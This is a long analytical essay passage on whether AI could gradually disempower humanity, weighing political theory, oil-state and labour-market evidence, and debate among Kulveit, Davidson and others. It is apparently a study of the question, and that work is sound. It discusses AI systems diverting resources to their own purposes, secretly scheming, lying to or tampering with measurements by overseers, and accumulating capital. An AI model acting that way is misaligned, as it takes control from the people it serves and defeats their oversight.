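*Three Conceptions of Democratic Control* (Philip Pettit, 2008) distinguishes influencing something, which means making a difference to it, from controlling it, which means making a difference in a direction one wants. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies illustrates this with a man who stands in the road waving his arms. Drivers will notice him and change what they are doing, so he has some influence over the traffic. But he can't direct it unless they recognise his signals and accept his authority, as they would a police officer's. The essay warns that citizens of a supposed democracy could be in the same position as this man if politicians reacted to them without moving policy the way they wanted.

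An assembly of ordinary citizens drawn by lot is a harder case. It will probably decide much as the whole population would, because it resembles the population. Pettit counts this as a form of popular control, since people set up the assembly for that reason and would have arranged things differently if they had expected it to decide otherwise. But once the assembly is sitting, the public may be unable to change its decisions. The public is then like a woman who has set a thermostat and locked the box. She chose the temperature, but she is no longer steering it unless she can reopen the box. The ability to change a goal is therefore an important part of control for anyone who delegates to a machine, and Chin and colleagues include it in their definition.

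### Feedback without a goal

A price system has feedback that looks much like a thermostat's. After a bad harvest the price of wheat rises, so some people eat potatoes instead and farmers sow more wheat for next year, and the price comes down again. But nobody has set a price for it to return to. If people come to like bread more, the price settles wherever the new demand and supply meet, rather than returning to its old level. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl also rolls back to the bottom without having a goal.

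Inflation is different where a central bank has a target. In Britain the government sets the target at 2% a year, and the Bank of England raises or lowers interest rates to meet it. The control is far from perfect. Inflation went above 11% in October 2022 and didn't return to 2% until May 2024, but people measured the gap between inflation and the target and acted to close it.

The people in a price system still steer their own firms and households, as a baker does when she changes her supplier because flour has become more expensive. But the fact that everyone steers their own affairs doesn't mean that humanity steers the whole system, even partly.

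Suppose 60 people each drive home across a river every evening. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes one minute for every car that uses it, so it takes 60 minutes if they all do. Each driver wants to get home as soon as possible, and the bridge is never slower than the ring road, so they all take it and spend an hour in the car. Each driver steers well towards that goal, but together they produce a traffic jam that none of them wants. If half of them took the ring road, the other half would get home in 30 minutes and the average would fall to 45. But anyone on the ring road could then save 29 minutes by switching to the bridge, so the arrangement wouldn't last.

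The town council could steer the jam by counting the cars and raising a toll until only about 30 drivers still used the bridge. The drivers would keep choosing for themselves, but the council would have a goal for the overall result. Local steering adds up to steering of the whole only when somebody connects it to a goal for the whole. Otherwise, the overall result may be good, as when Hayek's buyers economised on tin, or it may be bad.

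Even deliberate projects can slip out of anyone's control. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas write that people chose some of the forces that shape the world but can no longer easily change them, even when circumstances are quite different from those they planned for. They also observe that a large project's support and the competence of its supporters don't seem to explain very well whether it succeeds.

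Nations have occasionally tried to set up steering on a larger scale. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, where he raises his objection, Garfinkel mentions the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control. The plan failed mostly because of politics, and he thinks people could miss a chance to coordinate over AI in the same way. A reader of the post suggested that AI might take away humanity's potential to control its future, which it could have even if it has never had actual control. That suggestion answers the objection without the inputs reply. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance would be bad only if people would have chosen a better future than the default one.

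### Five cases

The table below compares steering with two other relations a group can have to a particular outcome: causal contribution and counterfactual dependence.

| Group and outcome | Did they help to produce it? | Did it depend on what they wanted? | Did they steer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses and the harvest | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Enslaved workers and the cotton crop | Yes | Hardly, though it depended on their labour | No |
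| Growers and buyers, and the price of wheat | Yes | Yes, as a group | No |
| Speakers and changes in their language | Yes | Partly, more for new words than for vowels | No |
| A central bank and inflation | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes, towards a target that the government may set |

Only the central bank steers, but the other four cases differ from one another. Although neither the wheat buyers nor the enslaved workers steered the outcomes they helped produce, the buyers' wishes affected the price, while the workers' wishes hardly affected what the plantation grew. We miss this difference if we ask only whether somebody was steering. It is what matters to the inputs reply, because a defender fears that people could move from the wheat buyers' position to one in which their wishes have no effect.

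### Two meanings of "control"

The first premise of the incoherence objection is that disempowerment is the loss of control over humanity's course, and the second is that such control needs a steerer. If "control" means steering in both, the second premise is true by definition, but the first does not describe what worries a defender of the inputs reply, since she agrees that nobody steers. If "control" means that outcomes depend on what people want, the first premise is close to her worry, but the second is false, because the price of wheat depends on what people want and nobody steers it. The objection refutes her only if "control" has the looser meaning in the first premise and the stricter one in the second.

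People can lose influence over an outcome that none of them steered. Suppose a government closes the wheat market and draws next year's price out of a hat. Bakers and their customers never steered the price, but when they wanted more bread, it rose and farmers grew more wheat. Now their wanting more bread makes no difference to the price.

The objection does succeed against anyone who claims that humanity steers its course today and that AI will take over the steering. Defenders of the warning have also invited the objection by using the word "control" loosely. Kulveit and colleagues describe voting and consumer choice as explicit "human control mechanisms", though a shopper controls little beyond what she buys. They also use "influence" in the same summary, and that word better describes what they fear people will lose.

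Garfinkel doesn't make this mistake. He objects only to the phrase, calls his objection somewhat pedantic, and still worries about lost influence. Lee comes closer to making it, but people could lose even the nudges he allows for.

### Whether dependence is power

A critic can accept all this and still reasonably reply that mere dependence is too weak to be called power, so losing it is not disempowerment. The traffic jam depends on what the drivers want. If 20 of them preferred to stay late at the office, crossing the bridge would take only 40 minutes. But it would be strange to say that the drivers have power over the jam when they sit in it every evening wishing it would go away. If AI systems drove all the cars and sent half of them round the ring road, the jam would no longer depend on the drivers' choices, and the average driver would get home 15 minutes sooner. The critic can fairly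 ask why anyone should regret that change.

The defender can reply that wheat differs from the traffic jam in the way Pettit's distinction suggests. When more people want bread, farmers grow more wheat, so buyers' wishes move the result in roughly the direction they want, even though nobody is watching the total. In the jam, each driver's wish to get home quickly makes everyone slower. The defender should therefore count the end of such dependence as a loss only where it worked in people's favour. This makes her claim more plausible but narrower, because she has to show case by case that the dependence benefited people.

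She can also point out that AI may take over steering in the strict sense, at a lower level. Chin and colleagues insist that any question about control must specify who has it and at what level. The baker steers her bakery. If an AI system takes over her purchasing, recipes and prices, and she can no longer change its goals, she has lost the steering that the objection says nobody had. The critic will answer that bakers go out of business every week without anyone calling humanity disempowered. That is true, but a baker who closes her shop today can usually find something else to run, or at least a household to manage. If AI took over most of the places where people steer anything, the baker would have much less to move on to.

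The critic is still right that we normally say someone has power only if she can use it, and no single buyer can use the effect that all buyers together have on the price of wheat. Buyers could use it by deliberately acting together, for example by refusing to buy until the price fell, but this would work only as long as somebody needed their money.

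## Consent, taxes and soldiers: the power that comes from being needed

Leverage is the power to obtain concessions by withholding something others need, as dockworkers do when they strike or wheat buyers would in a boycott. People can also have leverage without using it, because those who depend on them often give way in advance to avoid trouble.

Suppose a bakery earns £1,000 a day before wages. If the bakers walked out, the owner could make £200 a day by reselling another bakery's loaves, and the bakers could earn £300 between them elsewhere. Together they make £500 more than they would apart. If they split that gain evenly, the bakers get £550 and the owner £450. Then a company starts selling a machine that would earn the owner £600 a day, after its costs, without the bakers. The gain from working together falls to £100, so an even split now gives the bakers £350 and the owner £650. She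 still makes £50 more by keeping them, so she never buys the machine. The bakers lose £200 a day, without any strike, because she could now manage without them.

Leverage also requires that people can refuse without suffering too much for it. A cotton planter needed his enslaved workers at least as much as a bakery owner needs her baker, but he could have them whipped if they stopped work. So when a ruler or an employer depends on people, we can conclude only that those people might have leverage.

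### Why the many obey the few

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people would obey one man who was often weaker than any of them. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must be lending him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. La Boétie concluded that if they stopped supporting him, he would fall without a fight, like a statue without its pedestal. They seldom do this, he explained, because five or six people close to the tyrant profit from his rule, six hundred profit under them and six thousand under those, until a large part of the country has a stake in keeping him.

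The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, was also surprised at how easily the few govern the many. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By this he meant people's belief that the government benefits them, or that it has a right to rule and they have a right to their property. Even despots, he thought, depended on the opinion of their soldiers. The sultan of Egypt might drive his "harmless subjects, like brute beasts" against their wishes, but he had to lead his Mamluk soldiers "like men, by their opinion". So the soldiers had leverage over the sultan, while the peasants may have had hardly any.

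Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the idea into a practical theory of resistance. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who obey and help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, which people can withdraw. He adds that power can be a "reserve capacity" that has influence merely by existing, as in the bakery. Isolated people can rarely use it, because a united government can deal with them one at a time, so he stresses the importance of unions, churches, towns and other bodies that can act independently.

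In his review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin points out that consent in this theory includes passive acquiescence as well as active support. He thinks a simple division into rulers and subjects fits a dictatorship better than it fits capitalism or a bureaucracy, where most people give some orders and take others. This criticism is fair, and it implies that withdrawing consent is harder than La Boétie supposed, since a clerk who wants to stop supporting the system also depends on it for her wages.

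Two of Sharp's remarks show how AI could weaken the power of disobedience. He says that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people disobey and how far the rulers depend on them. If rulers don't depend on them at all, disobedience has no effect, however many people join in. He also says that rulers need more help the more closely they want to control people. That was true when someone had to listen to every tapped telephone, but a government whose AI systems did the listening could watch everybody with very little help.

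The political theorist Hannah Arendt saw this possibility early, in *On Violence* (1969). She distinguishes power, which always requires many people acting together, from violence, which relies on implements and can manage without many people up to a point. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, she says, but this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. In the Hungarian revolution, the weapons changed hands within a few hours. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Masters outnumbered by their slaves kept control because they stood by one another, and superior weapons alone would not have been enough.

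Arendt allows one exception, robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man destroy anyone he liked at the push of a button. *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an earlier version of the essay, had already quoted a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years". The forecast was far too early, but her reasoning doesn't depend on the date. A ruler with robot soldiers would at first still need engineers to build and repair them. The engineers would be in the position of Hume's Mamluks, but would lose that position if AI systems took over the engineering.

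She also suggests why terror has had limits. In her view, Stalin's officials relaxed his regime after his death because they realised that more terror would paralyse the whole country, even though it protected them well against revolt. This worried them because they needed people to work. If their factories and farms had run without people, they would have had one less reason to relax the terror.

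### What states get from their people

Modern states need people to pay taxes, run ministries, and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states serving their citizens. They argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

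On this account, the security forces restrain a government in two ways. The government can't badly mistreat the part of the population it recruits from, because its soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. AI-run forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government break up protests before they grew. Rulers would also have reason to prefer AI officials, which, if they worked as intended, would not take bribes, build their own factions or object to policies on grounds of conscience.

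Elections could continue. Politicians would still officially make the decisions, while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted the laws and applied them. But a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would lose less by ignoring how they voted, or by taking away some of their rights.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They say that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. The first reason is weak in a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. The government gains little by building schools for people it doesn't need to tax. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on the profits of AI to have the same incentives, only stronger, because oil states have some reason to develop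 other industries before the oil runs out and still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their customers reached shares like these, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had begun.

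Oil money doesn't always have the same result, as Drago and Laine acknowledge with a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's bought support with public services because they faced a threat of revolt. If this is right, people who are dangerous enough can extract concessions from a government that needs neither their taxes nor their work. Drago and Laine reply that such a government can always go back to repression, and that cheap autonomous drones may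 make armed revolt hopeless.

### Oil and democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between oil and autocracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored how democratic each state was from 0 to 10 and asked whether its reliance on oil exports predicted its score five years later, after allowing for its income, its earlier score and several other differences. He calculated that relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait would lower a state's score by about 1.5 points. Ross found some support for three explanations. The one closest to the argument about AI is that governments with oil money could tax less and spend more on patronage. The other two are that they could pay for stronger security forces, and that they could grow rich without the changes in work and education that often precede democracy.

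Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that results like these depend too much on comparing countries that differ in many ways besides oil, as Saudi Arabia and Denmark do. Using data on 168 countries from as far back as 1800, they compared each country with itself before and after it came to rely on oil or minerals. They also compared resource-rich countries with neighbours that had few resources. Neither comparison showed that resources generally lead to dictatorship, and some results pointed slightly the other way. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* made a similar objection to its comparison of Norway and the Congo, saying that the two countries differ in too many other ways for it to prove much.

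Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the effect began only around 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the oil money until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s, so governments couldn't live on it before then. This explanation is reasonable and fits the argument about leverage, but it relies on a much shorter period than Haber and Menaldo's. The evidence on oil therefore gives some support to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues but doesn't prove it. It also tests only one kind of dependence, since every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials.

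### When soldiers stop obeying

Research on popular uprisings tests La Boétie's idea more directly. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. They argue that this is partly because peaceful campaigns attract more people and are more likely to win over the government's supporters, including members of its security forces. In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth listed four things a campaign needs, with winning over such supporters second, after large, diverse and sustained participation.

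These figures are observational and may overstate how well peaceful methods work, because organisers may choose them where they already expect soldiers to sympathise. Arendt had made a similar point about Gandhi, whose campaign she thought would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But if shifting loyalties explain even part of the success of peaceful campaigns, automated security forces would remove one of the main ways unarmed people have won.

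Success has become rarer since. According to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline of peaceful campaigns partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the campaigns. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% since 2010. Recent campaigns have also relied heavily on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise than strikes.

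AI can't explain much of this decline, because governments in the 2010s needed workers and soldiers about as much as they had in the 1990s. The reliance on demonstrations suggests instead that people had leverage and didn't use it. Protesters who march and then go to work on Monday show the government how many they are, but don't withhold anything it needs. A government can therefore become harder to influence long before it stops needing its people.

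### Soldiers, schools and the vote

If being needed brings political rights, states should have extended the vote when they needed mass armies, but they did not always do so. Britain seems to fit. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to about 21 million. But many of the women who had made shells were under 30 and had to wait until 1928. Prussia is a worse fit, because it had conscription from 1814 but until 1918 weighted votes by how much tax people paid. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s.

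War may have had a clearer effect on taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries which raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top income tax rates much more than other countries did. They explain this by the argument that it was only fair to tax the rich more heavily if the state was conscripting poor men's sons. The soldiers' service strengthened that argument, but people still had to make it and win votes for it.

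Mass schooling is a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues, who cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan's work when they say that states educated their people because they depended on them. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Paglayan compared enrolment before and after each of 109 countries became democratic, using data covering about 200 years. On average, democracy made little or no difference to primary enrolment. State-controlled primary schooling had typically begun about a century before democracy, and in three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to it.

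So governments did invest in people who could not vote them out, as the argument about dependence would predict. But Paglayan's later paper, *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), suggests that they often did so to teach children obedience. Governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand schooling after civil wars and other internal conflicts, because they needed people's consent and wanted to produce it through schools. The children still learned to read, which may have helped some of them organise later. A government that could contain any revolt with machines would have less reason to teach either reading or obedience.

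### After the plague

The Black Death is the best-known example of workers gaining because they had become scarce. It reached Europe in 1347 and killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within a few years. English landowners tried to hold wages down, and a law of 1351 ordered labourers to accept their pre-plague wages. But landowners were also competing for tenants, so a serf who disliked his terms could slip away to another manor where the lord would ask few questions. Real wages roughly doubled over the following century, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England.

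In much of eastern Europe, lords responded to scarce labour by tying peasants down. A Polish law of 1520 required peasants to work at least one day a week on the lord's land, and by the seventeenth century many owed three days or more. The Russian law code of 1649 bound peasants to their estates and let lords reclaim runaways however long ago they had fled. These laws were not another response to the plague, which had come long before and may have killed fewer people in Poland than in England. But labour was scarce in both regions, and peasants became freer in England and less free in eastern Europe.

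The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a scarcity of labour can itself be a reason for serfdom. Where land is plentiful, free peasants can farm their own, so a landowner who wants workers has to stop them leaving. The historian Robert Brenner explained the difference between western and eastern Europe by how well peasants could resist. In his view, western villages had long experience of defending their common rights against lords, while many eastern villages had grown up under the lords' direction and were less able to act together.

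Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky put the two effects of scarcity into one mathematical model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). When workers are scarce, what each one produces is worth more, so a lord gains more by forcing them to work. But workers also have better opportunities elsewhere, which makes it harder to hold them. Either effect can be stronger. In the bakery example, if the owner could have runaway bakers arrested, they would lose the £300 they could earn elsewhere. An even split of the gain would then give them £400 a day instead of £550, although she would need them just as much.

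Being needed does not guarantee good treatment, or even the power to refuse. Serfs and enslaved people were needed and still had very bad lives, which counts against David Duvenaud's remark to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Duvenaud is more convincing when he says that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed educated and free citizens to compete with other states. Rulers had needed peasants for thousands of years before that without giving them much in return. An overseer can easily see whether someone is picking cotton but not whether an engineer is thinking hard, so an employer who wants good engineering needs the engineer to be at least somewhat willing.

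It is harder to say whether a government must need people in order to treat them well. Most countries look after pensioners and severely disabled people who do no paid work, but these people have relatives who work and vote, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. Norway treats its citizens well despite its oil wealth, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to run the country. No state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people at once. The evidence suggests only that a government may be kind to people it doesn't need, but that they have few ways to make it be kind. The main exception is when a government gives way because people can hurt it, as in Oman.

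### Would people fight back?

Jedlička thinks that people would use this power to resist. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that would speed up disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it down. They discuss revolt only in passing and assume that AI-run security forces would contain it. Yet disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots that began in 1830. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived.

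His second example is stronger than he makes it. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) counts the Swing Riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compares the counts with the results of the 1831 election. Voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. The rioters were labourers whom farmers were replacing with machines, and most of them couldn't vote, but they helped to change the constitution. They gained little themselves, since the act gave the vote mainly to middle-class householders.

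A defender of the warning can reply that resistance works by withholding things that AI may replace. Workers can't strike if nobody employs them, a tax boycott is useless if the state lives on taxes from AI companies, and mutiny is impossible without human soldiers. The thousands of troops who faced the Luddites obeyed their orders, but the government could never be quite sure they would. People without work would still have time to block roads and occupy buildings, but Duvenaud thinks this free time would make things worse for them. If 30% or 40% of the population had that much of it, he says, a state that tolerated as much protest as it does today would collapse, so even a democratic government would feel forced to restrict protest. The government would also have less reason to let people move about freely once it no longer needed them to get to work.

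This reply works well against a revolt that comes after AI has replaced most workers and soldiers, but much less well against earlier resistance, which is what Jedlička expects. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives. He also notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers and farm labourers were. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a country whose workers slowed AI down would fall behind its rivals, but that does not show that people would fail to resist.

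Jedlička sees reasons why resistance might fail. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry may form a bloc that defends it, much as La Boétie's six hundred defended the tyrant, and a government that suppresses a revolt can emerge stronger. He doesn't predict who would win, so his objection makes gradual disempowerment less certain but doesn't show that people would keep their influence.

In 2023, when studios still needed people to write scripts, Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. Workers who wait until they have been replaced will have no labour left to withhold. The bakery example suggests that their position weakens even earlier, as soon as the employer could buy a machine to replace them. Someone who watches only for lost jobs may therefore notice the change after much of the workers' leverage has gone.

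## Ownership: can human wants still direct an economy that needs no human work?

Workers who have lost their jobs to machines can't strike, but some of them will still own shares, savings or land. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power at the research organisation Forethought, bases an objection to Kulveit and colleagues on this ownership in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he argues that humans will by default own the factories and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will come from capital and go to people, who will spend it on what they want.

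Davidson adds that if AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because anyone with enough hardware can run more copies. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. Since only a small fraction of people own much capital, Davidson expects economic power to become very concentrated among humans. He can imagine everyone losing power even after engineers have solved AI alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

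The customer in the coffee example got her money mainly by working. Davidson argues that a customer who lives on dividends can still buy coffee, and that growers will still serve her.

### Wages when machines can do everything

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses a very simple model of such an economy:

Y = A F(K, L + M).

In this model, output depends on technology, ordinary capital, human workers, and machines that can do anything a worker can. The model adds workers and machines together, so a firm can swap one for the other. Suppose 100 workers earn 60% of output, and investors then build 900 machines that each do one person's work. If ordinary capital also grows tenfold, wages don't have to fall, but the workers now earn 6% of an economy ten times as large. If it grows more slowly, each worker has less equipment and wages fall too.

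Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how an economy might stop needing human work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) They divide work into many small tasks, some of which need far more computing to automate than others. As long as enough tasks still need people, automation can raise wages, because it makes everything except human work more plentiful. In their scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. Output then grows by 18% a year.

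In the model, wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain for people and investment keeps pace with automation. At some speeds of automation, labour's share of income even approaches 100%. A society could also keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages but not about labour's share of income. In his model, a worker earns at most what it would cost to run the computers that could replace her. Total wages don't fall below their old level, because people could set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. He notes that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

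Computing power keeps growing in this model, while the amount of human work does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the higher figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁷. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰, his formula would limit labour's share of income to

8 × 10²⁷ / (10³⁰ + 8 × 10²⁷) ≈ 0.8%.

He mentions an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make labour's share of income practically zero. Most income would go to the owners of the computers.

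*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how much this depends on machines being able to do everything. If one essential physical task remains beyond them, labour can keep a fixed share of income for ever. The proof makes the strong assumption that physical work always earns the same fraction of income, however cheap thinking becomes.

In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the share of income that goes to AI software also falls to zero, because software can spread to all available hardware. Hardware then limits production, so nearly all income goes to the owners of chips and robots.

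Davidson and Kulveit could both accept these models. The models explain why income would move from workers to owners, but they can't show whether the owners would still be people, or whether people would still decide how to use the money.

### Who would have the money

Labour's share of income is still far from zero. In US businesses outside farming, it was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. AI probably explains little of the decline, because most of it came before today's systems. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Matthew Rognlie that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs. It also describes the evidence on whether AI is displacing workers across the economy as mixed.

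Wealth is much more concentrated than income. Growiec and colleagues compare the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households held nearly 32% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, and the poorer half held about 2.5%, according to Federal Reserve estimates. If wages disappeared and nothing else changed, most households in the poorer half would have to live on what the state or their relatives gave them.

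### Moving a tenth of the spending

Suppose that a country spends £100 on finished goods and services, and that output follows spending pound for pound. People do £70 of the spending. If they move a tenth of it from meat to vegetables, £7 of output shifts. If people do only £5 of the spending, the same change of mind shifts 50p. In general,

shift = £100 × h × c,

where h is the human share of spending and c is the fraction that people move. Wages don't appear in the formula, so if people replace their lost wages with dividends, h can stay the same.

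Now suppose the country has 100 inhabitants. At first, 95 workers together spend £50 of wages and five owners together spend £20 of profits. Then machines take all the jobs, and the owners receive and spend the whole £70. Moving a tenth of all human spending still shifts £7 of output, but the amount the 95 former workers can shift this way has fallen from £5 to nothing, while the amount the owners can shift has risen from £2 to £7.

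One way to count the people whose wants affect output is to square each person's share of human spending, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total. The answer is 100 if everybody spends the same amount and 1 if one person does all the spending. In this country the count falls from about 46 to 5.

So Davidson is right that the end of wages need not reduce the human share of spending, but nearly everyone in the example has still lost their influence over what the economy produces. A defender of the inputs reply can accept his objection and say that most people, not all, lose their influence. She can't then say that humanity as a whole has lost its influence. The remedy may also be different, since the people who lost their influence could in principle get it back from other people.

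Five people might not want £70 worth of goods, and might invest most of their income instead. Korinek and Suh's formula and parameter values imply that once the economy is growing by 18% a year, people save 56% of output and consume 44%. Moving a tenth of their consumption would then shift £4.40. The owners' wants still direct the investment if they are saving for something they or their children will eventually use. If they never use it, and the machines mostly build more machines, the economy starts to resemble the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, where nearly all activity serves computations unrelated to human goals, even though people could still legally own every machine.

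### Owners who leave every choice to machines

The formula assumes that when people change their minds, their orders change too, which may not happen if AI agents do the ordering. If r is the fraction of a change that the agents pass on, the shift becomes £100 × h × c × r. Suppose people do £70 of the spending through agents that pass on one-fourteenth of each change. The shift is then 50p, the same as if people did only £5 of the spending themselves. Delegation can therefore reduce people's influence as much as losing nearly all their money would.

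One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that owners would keep control if three conditions held. AI systems would have to be aligned well enough that their makers could easily stop them from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements. Powerful societies would have to withhold strong property rights from AI systems until they were fairly sure that the systems shared human values. And there could be no world conflict that people would risk humanity's destruction to win. Owners would then know what their AI systems were doing and could change it. The commenter was not certain of any of this, and saw perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would secretly scheme against them.

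One of the paper's authors replied that people would probably manage to prevent serious lies, but that much of the harm businesses do requires no lying. The author expected the condition about property rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push firms to let AI systems make decisions that people could not properly oversee. The author added that owners already know little about what they own, and that many chief executives don't really understand most of what goes on in their companies.

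The reader answered that shareholders' ignorance does them little harm, because companies still work largely in their interests and they can spend the profits as they like. This is a good answer as long as owners choose what to buy. If an agent also spends the profits, a steady income doesn't show that the owner has any influence.

Davidson tries to construct the strongest version of the warning himself. In his story, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that give their owner a little of what she wants and divert more than 99% of the resources to the systems' own purposes. People adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, and those who object own a shrinking share of the economy. He finds the story coherent and more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely. It also requires the AI systems to be misaligned.

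Kulveit replies in the same thread that this depends on what "misaligned" means. An AI could do what its developer wants, and settle conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and people could still lose their influence. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution, and thinks the person nominally in charge often serves it more than they direct it. Davidson asks why such people wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies could fail to coordinate when so few of them would have to agree. Davidson's argument is convincing if these people do direct their organisations. But a chief executive who would lose her job for slowing the company down may have little use for her formal authority over its AI systems.

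### AI systems with money of their own

Davidson's objection would fail if AI systems came to own much of the capital, but he sees no reason why competition should lead to that. An owner can compete by telling her AI systems to make as much money as possible without consulting her, and she still keeps the profits. This is a strong point, because the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe gives people a reason to hand over decisions but not property.

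Growiec and colleagues consider how AI systems might come to own property. Companies could give AI systems authority over their earnings to win market share, or courts could recognise AI systems as legal persons. An AI could also hold property through a cooperative human, or illegally. The result would be what they call a dual economy, in which people and AI systems both accumulate capital and the human part gradually becomes insignificant.

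AI systems could come to own most capital even if they start with very little. Suppose they own 1% of all capital and reinvest everything they earn, so that their holdings grow by 15% a year. People consume much of what they earn, so their holdings grow by 5% a year. After 51 years, the AI systems own more than half of all capital, although people are about twelve times as rich as at the start and nobody has taken anything from them. If both groups spend in proportion to what they own, a change in what people want then has about half its former effect on output.

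Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems. A country without its own chips, robots or AI companies could therefore experience something very like the disempowerment of all its citizens, even if every machine in the world had a human owner.

David Duvenaud, in his interview with Wiblin, expects trouble later, when the machine economy has grown enough to make land or energy scarce. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land while others in the economy come to regard this as criminally decadent, because the same acre and sunlight could support millions of virtual beings. Even before anyone questioned the family's right to the land, its cost might rise faster than their income, with rent going up twentyfold, say, while they became only twelve times as rich.

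### Aristocrats and kings

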